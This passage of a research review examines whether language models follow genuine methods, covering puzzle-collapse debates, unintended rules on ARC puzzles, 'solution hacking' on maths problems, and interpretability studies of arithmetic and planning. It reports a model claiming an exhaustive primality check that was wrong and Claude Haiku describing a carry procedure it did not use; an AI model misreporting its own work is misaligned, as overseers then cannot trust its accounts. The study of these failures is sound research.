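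Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. The most damaging objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Apple's program had nevertheless marked every attempt at these sizes as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from their revised paper, but pointed out that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

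Lawsen also argued that long answers ran into limits on output. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 discs. Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed before nine discs, and proposed that they had chosen to stop early. One model had written that it would cut its list short to avoid making it too long. But this does not fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues describe, because abbreviating a correct list leaves moves out rather than introducing illegal ones. With eight discs, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

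For his third argument, Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They succeeded nearly every time, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't test whether a model can follow the logic itself.

In July 2026 Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onward "do not suffer from this issue". He added that it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the four puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model. Kambhampati thinks Apple found the limit of the models' trained ability to follow steps, and that newer models have extended this limit, though unevenly.

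The nearest evidence comes from GPT-5, which preceded the models Bubeck had in mind. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind at each level. On at least nine kinds, GPT-5 solved none of the hard puzzles, and on five of those nine it also wrote far less than at the level below. In Galaxies, its output fell from about 17,800 tokens at the normal level to 5,400 at the hard level. GPT-5 also solved four of the five hard Solo puzzles but none of the five easy ones. This looks like a fault in the test, because a model limited by difficulty would be expected to do better on the easy puzzles.

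### What a collapse shows about having an algorithm

A small error can ruin a long list of moves or a long proof, even when the method is sound. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent and can't be corrected, it completes n moves correctly with probability pⁿ. The Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves, so a model that is 99.9% accurate on each move solves it only about 36% of the time.

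| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A steep fall in the score for whole puzzles can therefore come from a constant and very low rate of slips, so the 36% doesn't mean that the model knows the method only a third of the time. The formula also assumes that the model never corrects itself. If it corrected nine slips out of ten, its accuracy per move would in effect rise from 99.9% to 99.99%, and it would solve the ten-disc puzzle 90% of the time.

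But a constant error rate per move does not explain Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. If that means a 95% success rate, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%, and it should have solved eight discs about two-thirds of the time. Almost none of the eight-disc solutions in its thinking were correct. It also made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with ten, so the larger puzzle made even the opening moves less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from token sampling, so that randomness was not the cause.

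The Tower of Hanoi has a rule that is no harder to follow with 12 discs than with five. On every odd-numbered move, the solver shifts the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves that disc alone. Anyone who applied this rule and kept track of the pegs would have no reason to go wrong sooner on a bigger puzzle. The models in Apple's study evidently did not execute such a procedure reliably, though they could write the program for it, which suggests they had learned it at least as text.

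If a model's errors on River Crossing were independent, it would have to get 30% of its moves wrong to fail 98% of the time over 11 moves, which is too many to call slips. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web. That is a weak explanation for failures with three pairs, because the famous missionaries and cannibals puzzle is very similar and its standard solution also takes 11 crossings. Lawsen has a better explanation, which is that the Tower of Hanoi requires almost no search once the solver knows the rule, whereas River Crossing requires the solver to look ahead and reject moves that lead nowhere.

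Later experiments try to separate these abilities. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the solution strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, then shows it only the current position and asks for one move and the resulting position. A wrong move counts as a failure to apply the strategy, and a wrong position as a failure to keep track of the puzzle. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models worked through circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, their accuracy collapsed on the deepest circuits, although every request ran to completion. When they could write and run code, their success rate per step stayed much steadier. The interpreter did the long calculation, but the models still had to express the problem correctly, so misunderstanding the task does not fully explain the collapse without tools.

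### The same changes put to people

If an irrelevant change makes a correct answer wrong, the model's success depended on something that should not have mattered. GPT-4's results on Alice's family are a clear example. If the answer stays correct, the test rules out only the shortcuts that the change would have broken. For example, new names and numbers will not expose an addition rule that uses only the three columns to the right to work out carries, unless the numbers happen to produce a long run of carries. An audit of the model's method is therefore still needed to find out how it got its answer.

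A drop in accuracy on altered problems also doesn't show by itself that a model reasons less well than a person, since people make mistakes on them too. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one of the originals, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is just that three days have passed.

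Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 85% of the original problems right but only 51% of the altered versions. The 100 adults who took the same test got 51% of the originals right and 81% of the altered versions. Overall, the models scored 68% and the people 66%, so a single score across both versions would have hidden the difference.

The models' errors seem to come from memorizing the original riddles. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could complete it almost word for word, and models were more likely to get an altered riddle wrong when they remembered the original well. About 91% of these errors came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. But Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without its thinking mode and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the result may not hold for a model that reasons at length before answering. Even under these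 conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally.

Without the human group, readers could have taken the models' 51% as a sign that the altered riddles were confusing. A human comparison would also help with other results. For example, GPT-5.4 lost 15 points when the problems contained typing errors, which is hard to interpret without people's scores on the same misspelt problems.

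## Do models use the method the problem calls for?

Altered problems rarely reveal which method a model used, so some researchers grade the method as well as the answer. They ask the model to state its rule, test one rule on many inputs, or have experts read the model's written steps.

### Right grids from unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and three test grids per puzzle, for 480 items in total. The models received the grids as rows of digits,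 one digit per colour, and had to give both the finished grid and their rule in words. The human participants, who took part in an earlier study, saw the grids as pictures.

OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, and people got 73.0%. The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended if it used the concept behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them.

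| Rule given with a correct grid | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 22.4% | 3.2% |
| Incorrect | 9.2% | 4.1% |
| Missing or unclear | 0% | 18.8% |

In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours, each coded as a digit, and the answer is the middle colour. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the second-smallest digit among the colours that appeared least often, or the only digit if there was just one. This rule fitted every demonstration and gave the right answer. Both rules give 5 for a row coded 2, 5, 8, but if the row is 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5. The digits are arbitrary labels, so renumbering the colours alone would break Claude's rule.

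o3 clearly used more unintended rules than people did, but the overall gap is hard to measure. It gave both a correct grid and an intended rule on about 53% of all items. For people the figure is somewhere between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the missing or unclear rules were really intended ones. People also had no digits to exploit. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as text, which nobody has tested. Their argument is only that a high score on the text version does not establish the humanlike abstraction that ARC was designed to measure.

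They also replaced the digits in two public ARC sets with symbols such as "?" and "#". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on the first set and from 23% to 15% on the second, harder set. Some of its success therefore depended on the digits, although the symbols may also have been harder to read.

With images, by contrast, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. o3 got 5.6% of the grids right without Python and 29.2% with it, but in the Python runs it stated the intended rule on 40.0% of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 5.8% of the grids right and stated the intended rule on 23.5% of items. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put objects slightly out of place. In Firestone's terms, performance overstated competence on text puzzles and understated it on image puzzles.

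All of this relies on the stated rules. The rules matched the finished grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, though that doesn't prove the rules produced the grids. The rules also changed between runs. When the researchers ran o3 three times on 48 items, its rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% of them.

People also settle for partial rules. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers that more than a thousand people and two open-weight reasoning models gave to ARC puzzles. They had a language model make small edits to a correct program and kept the versions that reproduced a particular wrong answer. They found such versions for about half of the human errors and about half of the machine errors. These programs tended to be simpler than the correct ones. Of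 the human errors they reproduced, about 21% came from rules that fitted some but not all of the demonstrations, and another 1.7% came from rules that fitted every demonstration but didn't give the official answer. For Qwen3.5-27B, the more accurate of the two models, these figures were 40% and 6.7%.

The most common mistake, for both people and models, was to apply the right operation based on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, for example, people coloured the rightmost shape red instead of the odd one out. The method finds a rule that could have produced an answer, but the solver may have used a different one. Still, the results suggest that machines are not alone in preferring convenient rules.

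### Ten inputs for one rule

A model can get a single grid right by using an unintended rule that happens to work on that grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for ConceptARC-100, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The best of the eight open-weight reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test inputs right. It got at least one input right on 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23.2%.

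If every input were an independent trial with a 63.5% chance of success, the model would get all ten right on about 1% of puzzles (0.635^10). If it either knew the rule and applied it perfectly or knew nothing, it would get all ten right on 63.5% of puzzles and none right on the rest. The actual share of puzzles with all ten right is between 1% and 63.5%, which might suggest that the model partly knows its rules.

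But puzzles differ in difficulty, which by itself raises the share with ten correct answers. Suppose the model's successes within each puzzle are independent, and its chance of success on each input is 98% in a quarter of the puzzles, 70% in half of them and 16% in the last quarter. Its average is still 63.5%, but it gets all ten right on 22% of the puzzles. The 1% is therefore the lowest share that independent successes would produce on average, and a higher share doesn't show that the model uses a rule.

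Careless slips could also explain the 23%, but not why Qwen3.5-27B got at least one input right on 93.2% of the puzzles. A model that had the right rule for 70.5% of the puzzles and drew one grid in ten wrongly would get 63.5% of the inputs right and complete 25% of the puzzles, but it would get at least one input right on only about 70.5% of them. Qwen3.5-27B must therefore have found some correct answers on many puzzles without reliably having the rule.

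The model may have used rules that work only on some inputs. It may also have found the right rule only on some attempts, because it answered each input in a separate run and had to work out the rule again each time. A related experiment in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) makes the second explanation plausible. It tested five recent models on ARC puzzles in five ways. Each model had to write a program for the rule, recognise valid examples, invent a new one, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output. The models produced the correct grid on 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%.

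The researchers then took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and tested it ten more times with new material. When it had to start again from the demonstrations, it failed at least once on 15 of the puzzles, even though the programs it had already written kept passing on up to 10,000 new grids.

Faulty puzzles explain little of the low score on ConceptARC-100. The invalid ones were found and corrected in two rounds of manual checks, and for 69% of the puzzles, each of the ten inputs had a correct answer from at least one model. The number of demonstrations seems to matter more. A small transformer trained from scratch completed 2% of the puzzles when it learned from three examples of each, and 58% when it learned from 24. There is no human score for comparison, which matters because people who knew the rule might also get one of the ten grids wrong.

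Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's hidden states at the end of the third demonstration. They measured how often a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same label than to that of a puzzle with a different label. Chance is 50%. In the early layers, puzzles grouped mainly by grid layout. By layer 39 they grouped mainly by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. The score for operations peaked there at 73.4%, compared with 64.5% for ConceptARC's concepts and 57.7% for the criterion that selects which objects to change. The score for operations was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only puzzles with similar-looking grids.

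The model therefore seems to represent what has to be done in a puzzle, even across puzzles that look quite different. Its states group weakly by selection criterion, which fits the common error of applying the right operation to the wrong thing. But these are correlations, because the researchers did not alter the states to see whether the answers changed. The model may not use this structure when it solves a puzzle.

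### Solution hacking

In science and mathematics problems, researchers can examine a model's working. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, define solution hacking as reaching a correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the reasoning a problem is meant to test. They use three questions to identify it.

1. Does the shortcut replace an essential step, rather than an incidental one?
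2. Does it avoid the ability that the problem targets, rather than exercise that ability in an unusual way?
3. Does the working fail to establish the answer, showing only that the answer fits some of the conditions?

A method does not count as a hack just because it differs from the official solution. Testing candidates is acceptable if it is a recognised method for the problem and the check is conclusive.

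A panel of three language models classified 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems as hacks, compared with 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition of a hack covers only solutions with correct answers. Among correct answers to the competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems, the share of hacks ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1.

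To check the panel, experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The panel agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It flagged 61.2% of the solutions the experts called hacks and 17% of those they called clean. With these error rates, the panel overcounts hacks if fewer than about 30% of solutions are hacks and undercounts them if more are. The reported rates are therefore lower bounds only where hacks are common, although Ren and colleagues conclude that all of them are. False alarms could account for all of Gemini's 8.2% rate.

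The 17% false-alarm rate is probably too high for ordinary clean solutions, because the researchers deliberately included many that an earlier judge had flagged. It must also be far too high for textbook problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions. If false alarms are more common on hard problems, they explain part of the rise from 2.2% on textbook problems to 37.4% on hard ones. But the rise is too large for false alarms to explain all of it, and the experts found many hacks among the hard problems.

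The researchers then told three models not to use shortcuts and let them say when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the rate of hacks fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were correct and free of hacks fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues argue that this share should have risen if the models had been able to solve the problems properly.

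That is a reasonable reading for the hardest problems, where the models mostly gave up instead of finding a proper derivation. But 3.4 of the 8.2 points of accuracy that the models lost came from solutions that the panel considered clean, so the instructions also reduced good work. On competition mathematics, a milder version of the instructions, which asked for proof that the answer was necessary, raised the clean score from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models evidently take a shortcut even when they could solve the problem without one.

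### Six consecutive primes

The study's main example shows how difficult the definition is to apply. A problem gives a 32-digit number N, the product of six consecutive primes, and asks for the primes. The model calculated the sixth root of N, about 200,162.3. It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 to see which were prime, and multiplied runs of six primes until one product equaled N. Ren and colleagues call this a hack on all three counts. They say that a numerical search replaced the intended derivation, and that the model verified only that its candidate matched the product.

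The last objection is mistaken. Every whole number greater than 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, so if six primes multiply to N, no other set of primes can, and checking the product is enough to prove the answer. The model also had a good reason to look where it did. The sixth root of N is the geometric mean of the six primes, so some of them must be below it and some above, and there were only 35 odd numbers to test.

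Another of the study's examples is a real hack. The problem asks for the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model wrote down a formula it called "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and put in 1,038. The answer was right, but the check did not establish it, because many formulas agree on three small cases. The study puts both solutions in the same category, even though they differ in whether the working proves the answer.

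It is less clear whether the search for primes avoided the ability the problem was meant to test, because Ren and colleagues do not give the intended derivation. If the problem tests number theory, recognizing that the primes must lie around the sixth root may be most of the number theory in it, and the rest is calculation. An examiner who wanted a particular factoring technique could still object, but only that the model chose a different sound method. Evidence that the model had not done the checks it reported would be a better reason for suspicion. The experts caught one such case, in which a model claimed an exhaustive test had shown a number to be prime when it was 23² × 1,867.

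### Who decides what a problem calls for

ConceptARC's designers decide which rule each problem calls for. A few demonstrations always fit several rules, and ARC's creator, François Chollet, assumes that a simple combination of basic notions such as objects and numbers is a better description than a complicated one. By that standard, "take the middle colour" is better than Claude's rule about the second-smallest digit. But the standard reflects what people find simple, and Claude's rule also fits the demonstrations.

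Experts decide whether a solution counts as solution hacking, and they don't always find it easy. They marked some of their own labels as borderline and found about 3% of the sampled problems defective. The right verdict also depends on the subject. An early version of the researchers' judge flagged 75.5% of solutions to factual knowledge questions, even though those questions were meant to test recall.

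Using a model to judge the reasoning creates further problems. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) found that models checking mathematical work did well on standard solutions but much worse on unfamiliar ones, even when every step was valid. Models can also be too generous. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models graded solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the share they gave full marks ranged from 16.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 74.8% for OpenAI's o1.

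It is fairer to judge a method by whether it would also work on other problems of the same kind than by whether the examiner intended it. Claude's colour rule fails this test because it would stop working if someone renumbered the colours. Extrapolating from three small cases also fails, because a formula that fits three cases of another problem may be wrong. The prime search passes because it would find any six consecutive primes of a similar size.

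The method an examiner intended still matters when the exam is supposed to predict performance on different problems. A model that relies on finding candidates and checking them may do well when answers are short and easy to verify, but this approach helps less when the answer is a long formula or a proof. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues' panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but only 16% on PHYBench, a difficult physics benchmark. They suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than symbolic formulas, though they have not shown that this explains the difference.

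## What has been found inside a single pass?

Experts can grade a method only if the model writes one down. Many answers come from a single forward pass with no written working, so researchers have to examine the hidden states to explain them. Most of this research is either on small open models or by a company studying its own model, and it uses short questions with one-word answers.

### Reading a state and changing it

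*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama 3 8B, a small open model, completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". This prompt is four tokens long, and the correct next token is 158.

One of their tools was a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a hidden state. They trained one for each layer at each position to pick the answer from 1,000 numbers. Only probes at the final position succeeded, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

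A successful probe shows that a state contains information, but not that the model uses it. The final position holds information about both 226 and 68, so a powerful enough probe could do the subtraction itself. Linear probes reduce this risk because they can only take weighted sums. But even a linear probe can pick up a by-product that no later layer uses, and removing that by-product wouldn't change the model's output.

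Researchers have to alter a model's internal computation to find out what it uses to produce an answer. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama on "21 + 17 =", saved the output of one component, and inserted it at the same place during the run on "226 − 68 =". If 158 then becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the answer depends on that component's output. Using this technique, called activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where feed-forward networks in the later layers produce the answer. These components alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

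Pan, Liang and colleagues' (2026) survey of this research, *Opening the Black Box*, describes how Llama 2 models handled questions that need two facts. The models reliably recalled the first fact but often failed to apply it to the second, so a probe for the first fact would have succeeded on many questions that the models got wrong.

Patching tests only the components a researcher thinks of changing, while an attribution graph maps many more at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A single neuron (one of the numbers inside a feed-forward network) often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward networks from "features", units that are mostly inactive and often easier to interpret. One feature, for example, responds to the word "digital". For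 Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, they trained 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.

The graph for a prompt shows which active features strengthened or weakened which others, from the words of the prompt to the answer. Researchers remove the weakest connections, then group and label the remaining features by hand. The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening the same features in Haiku.

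### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have identified Texas as an intermediate step, or it could have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group both promoted "Austin". When the researchers changed the features, Haiku's output changed largely as the graph predicted. It named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and continued with something other than a capital when they suppressed the group that promotes capitals.

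They then tested the intermediate step. They took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the features for Texas in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones instead. Haiku answered "Sacramento". Changing the intermediate result had changed the answer to match, as the causal test of reasoning requires.

The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. Both routes favour Austin, so a reader can't tell from a correct answer which one produced it. The researchers did not suppress Dallas in the California experiment, so the route through the state must have been strong enough to override the direct one. But they chose the strength of the change, and had to increase it when they inserted places that were not American states. The experiment shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much it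 contributes without intervention.

A simpler task shows how separable such steps can be. Haiku can give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "opposite" with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym in all three languages. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the language, and leave the rest of the computation intact. The synonym features had to be set to six times their normal strength, so the substitution was imperfect. Still, the parts could not have been exchanged separately if Haiku had been repeating a memorised phrase.

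### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel routes for computing 36 + 59. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95.

This works because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is closer to it than to any other number ending in 5. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The model doesn't need to work out the carry separately, because the estimate already includes it. But the method is almost useless for long sums, because the estimate has to be just as close. For a ten-digit sum, it would have to be within 5 of a total in the billions, and finding it would be nearly as hard as doing the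 sum.

Ameisen and colleagues confirmed that the routes are largely separate. When they suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit became 8, as if both numbers had ended in 9. But suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that two sixes would suggest, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same estimate and last-digit features as before. In their view, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process.

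Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the last-digit route needs an intermediate step. Before a feature becomes active, the network adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second. If one feature had to respond to every pair of digits that sums to 5, its total would have to be positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made from the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network avoids this by first recognising particular combinations of digits, such as 6 with 9, and then connecting them to their sums. Even a small sum therefore takes several sequential steps inside one forward pass.

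The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. In one, Haiku had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998. They found the same feature active in tables of astronomical measurements, where it helped predict the minute at which an observation ended. Haiku thus applies a narrow rule in very different settings. Researchers do not yet know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

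### Narrow rules or turning dials

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a list of stored answers. For example, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. For 226 − 68, many of these small effects combine to raise the score of 158.

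Of the most important neurons, 91% matched a rule of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The drop was not larger because other rules still favoured the right answer. The problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But the matching neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score on the problems it got wrong.

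Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more orderly account of very similar models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In the hidden states, part of a number's representation grew steadily with the number, and other parts repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A part that repeats every T numbers behaves like the hand of a dial with T marks, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) give the hand's position for the number a. The growing part and the repeating parts together form a kind of helix.

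Adding two numbers then means turning each dial's hand by the first number and then by the second. For 36 + 59, the hand on the dial with ten marks turns 6 marks and then 9 more. That is 15 marks, or one full turn and 5 more, so it stops at 5. The hand on the dial with 100 marks stops at 95.

To check that GPT-J used this helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the internal state for the right one. The unmodified state raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. A copy rebuilt from only the nine numbers that describe the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical compression to nine numbers. The helix did worse than that compression on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

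The main gap in this account is how the model does the addition. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. The feed-forward networks could build that helix using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find that calculation in the network. They accept that rotating the helices may be one method among several.

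The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that is active when the ten-mark dial points to 5 also acts as a rule for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that fit both descriptions, along with some that no combination of dials can describe, such as features for sums that begin with a certain digit. They also found that simple rules feed into more precise ones, so they suggest the name "graph of heuristics" instead of "bag of heuristics".

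It remains unclear whether any of these models has a general procedure for addition. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right and Llama 3.1 got 98.0%, so neither carries out such a procedure perfectly. Even a perfect score would not have shown that a model had one, because each number was a single token and a table could easily hold the 10,000 answers. The evidence against memorisation comes from the models' internal structure.

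### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. Its first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the second compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit's. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Since the model writes one token at a time, it could instead have improvised the line and chosen a rhyme only at the end.

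Those features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. They promoted "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of change had no effect at any other token. In a sample of 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One of their examples for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests the feature carries some of the word's meaning as well as its sound.

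The forward pass at the line break therefore produces a result that later passes use, although the model has not written it down. This rules out pure improvisation in these poems. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the substitute network may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

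### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas, addition and rabbit examples were selected from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

They do not give a figure for each case, but the method's general error is large. The substitute network's outputs differed from those of Haiku's feed-forward networks by 21.7% on a standard measure of error. The graphs include this difference as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' sample graphs, from a smaller model, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started in error nodes.

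The graphs also take the attention weights as given rather than explaining them. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku chose B because a feature marked B as the correct option. It did not show the more important step of how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

These gaps weaken negative conclusions more than positive ones. If replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of California changes its answer from Austin to Sacramento, then that intermediate state affects the answer, regardless of what else the model computes. But a step missing from the graph may still occur in the part of the computation that the graph does not explain. The finding that Haiku estimated the sum of 36 and 59 is therefore more secure than the finding that it did not carry the 1.

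### Two facts that never appeared together

Dallas and Austin must appear together in many documents, so the right answer alone could not show that Haiku had used Texas. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) removed the questions that a direct association could answer. They illustrate the problem with the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate answer is 1984 and the final answer is the United States, but a model could answer correctly without working out the year, because the actress and the country often appear together.

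They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of them. They also dropped any question that a model could answer with the subject left out, and any reply that stated the intermediate fact. They counted only questions for which the model knew both facts separately. They tested 41 models on the dataset of 7,232 questions.

GPT-4o combined the facts correctly 84.5% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located, but only 5.7% of the time when it was a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost the same, at 82.6% and 6.7%. GPT-4o answered 92.8% of all the questions correctly when it could write out its steps, so missing facts don't explain its low score on years. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text more often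 presents facts about countries together, but they did not test this.

Without this filtering, the models' average score on a similar set of questions was about three times higher. But the country result is based on at most 166 questions, and the search could only approximate what was in each model's training data. For OLMo 7B, a small model with public training data, the researchers could check every training sequence. The model had learned both facts in 110 usable cases and combined them at some point in 13. In 12 of those 13, it had learned the separate facts first, as one would expect if it was combining them.

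This kind of filter can also exclude real reasoning. It would reject the Dallas question, although Haiku can reach the answer by first identifying Texas. A high score on unfiltered questions may overstate how often models combine facts, but a question having a possible shortcut does not show that the model used it.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented the facts so that they didn't have to search through training data. They taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay, that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and hundreds of similar facts about other characters. The training also included the combined question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, for 450 pairs of linked facts, but not for another 243. The models learned the separate facts perfectly and could usually combine them in writing,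 but without written steps their answers to the 243 untrained questions were no better than chance.

The order in which the facts were stored doesn't seem to explain the failure alone. A forward pass runs through the layers only once, so if the model finds Russ's spouse in layer 20 but stores her birthplace in layer 10, it can no longer look up the birthplace. But with facts distributed at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. The researchers also forced the first facts into the lower layers and the second into higher ones, but that didn't help. Extra training that rewarded the model for representing the intermediate person didn't help either.

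The models did better when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. Success with a shared document is weak evidence of reasoning because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a document that mentions both Russ and Showing lets the model learn a direct association between them. When the facts are in the prompt, the model only has to connect them, without retrieving them from its parameters.

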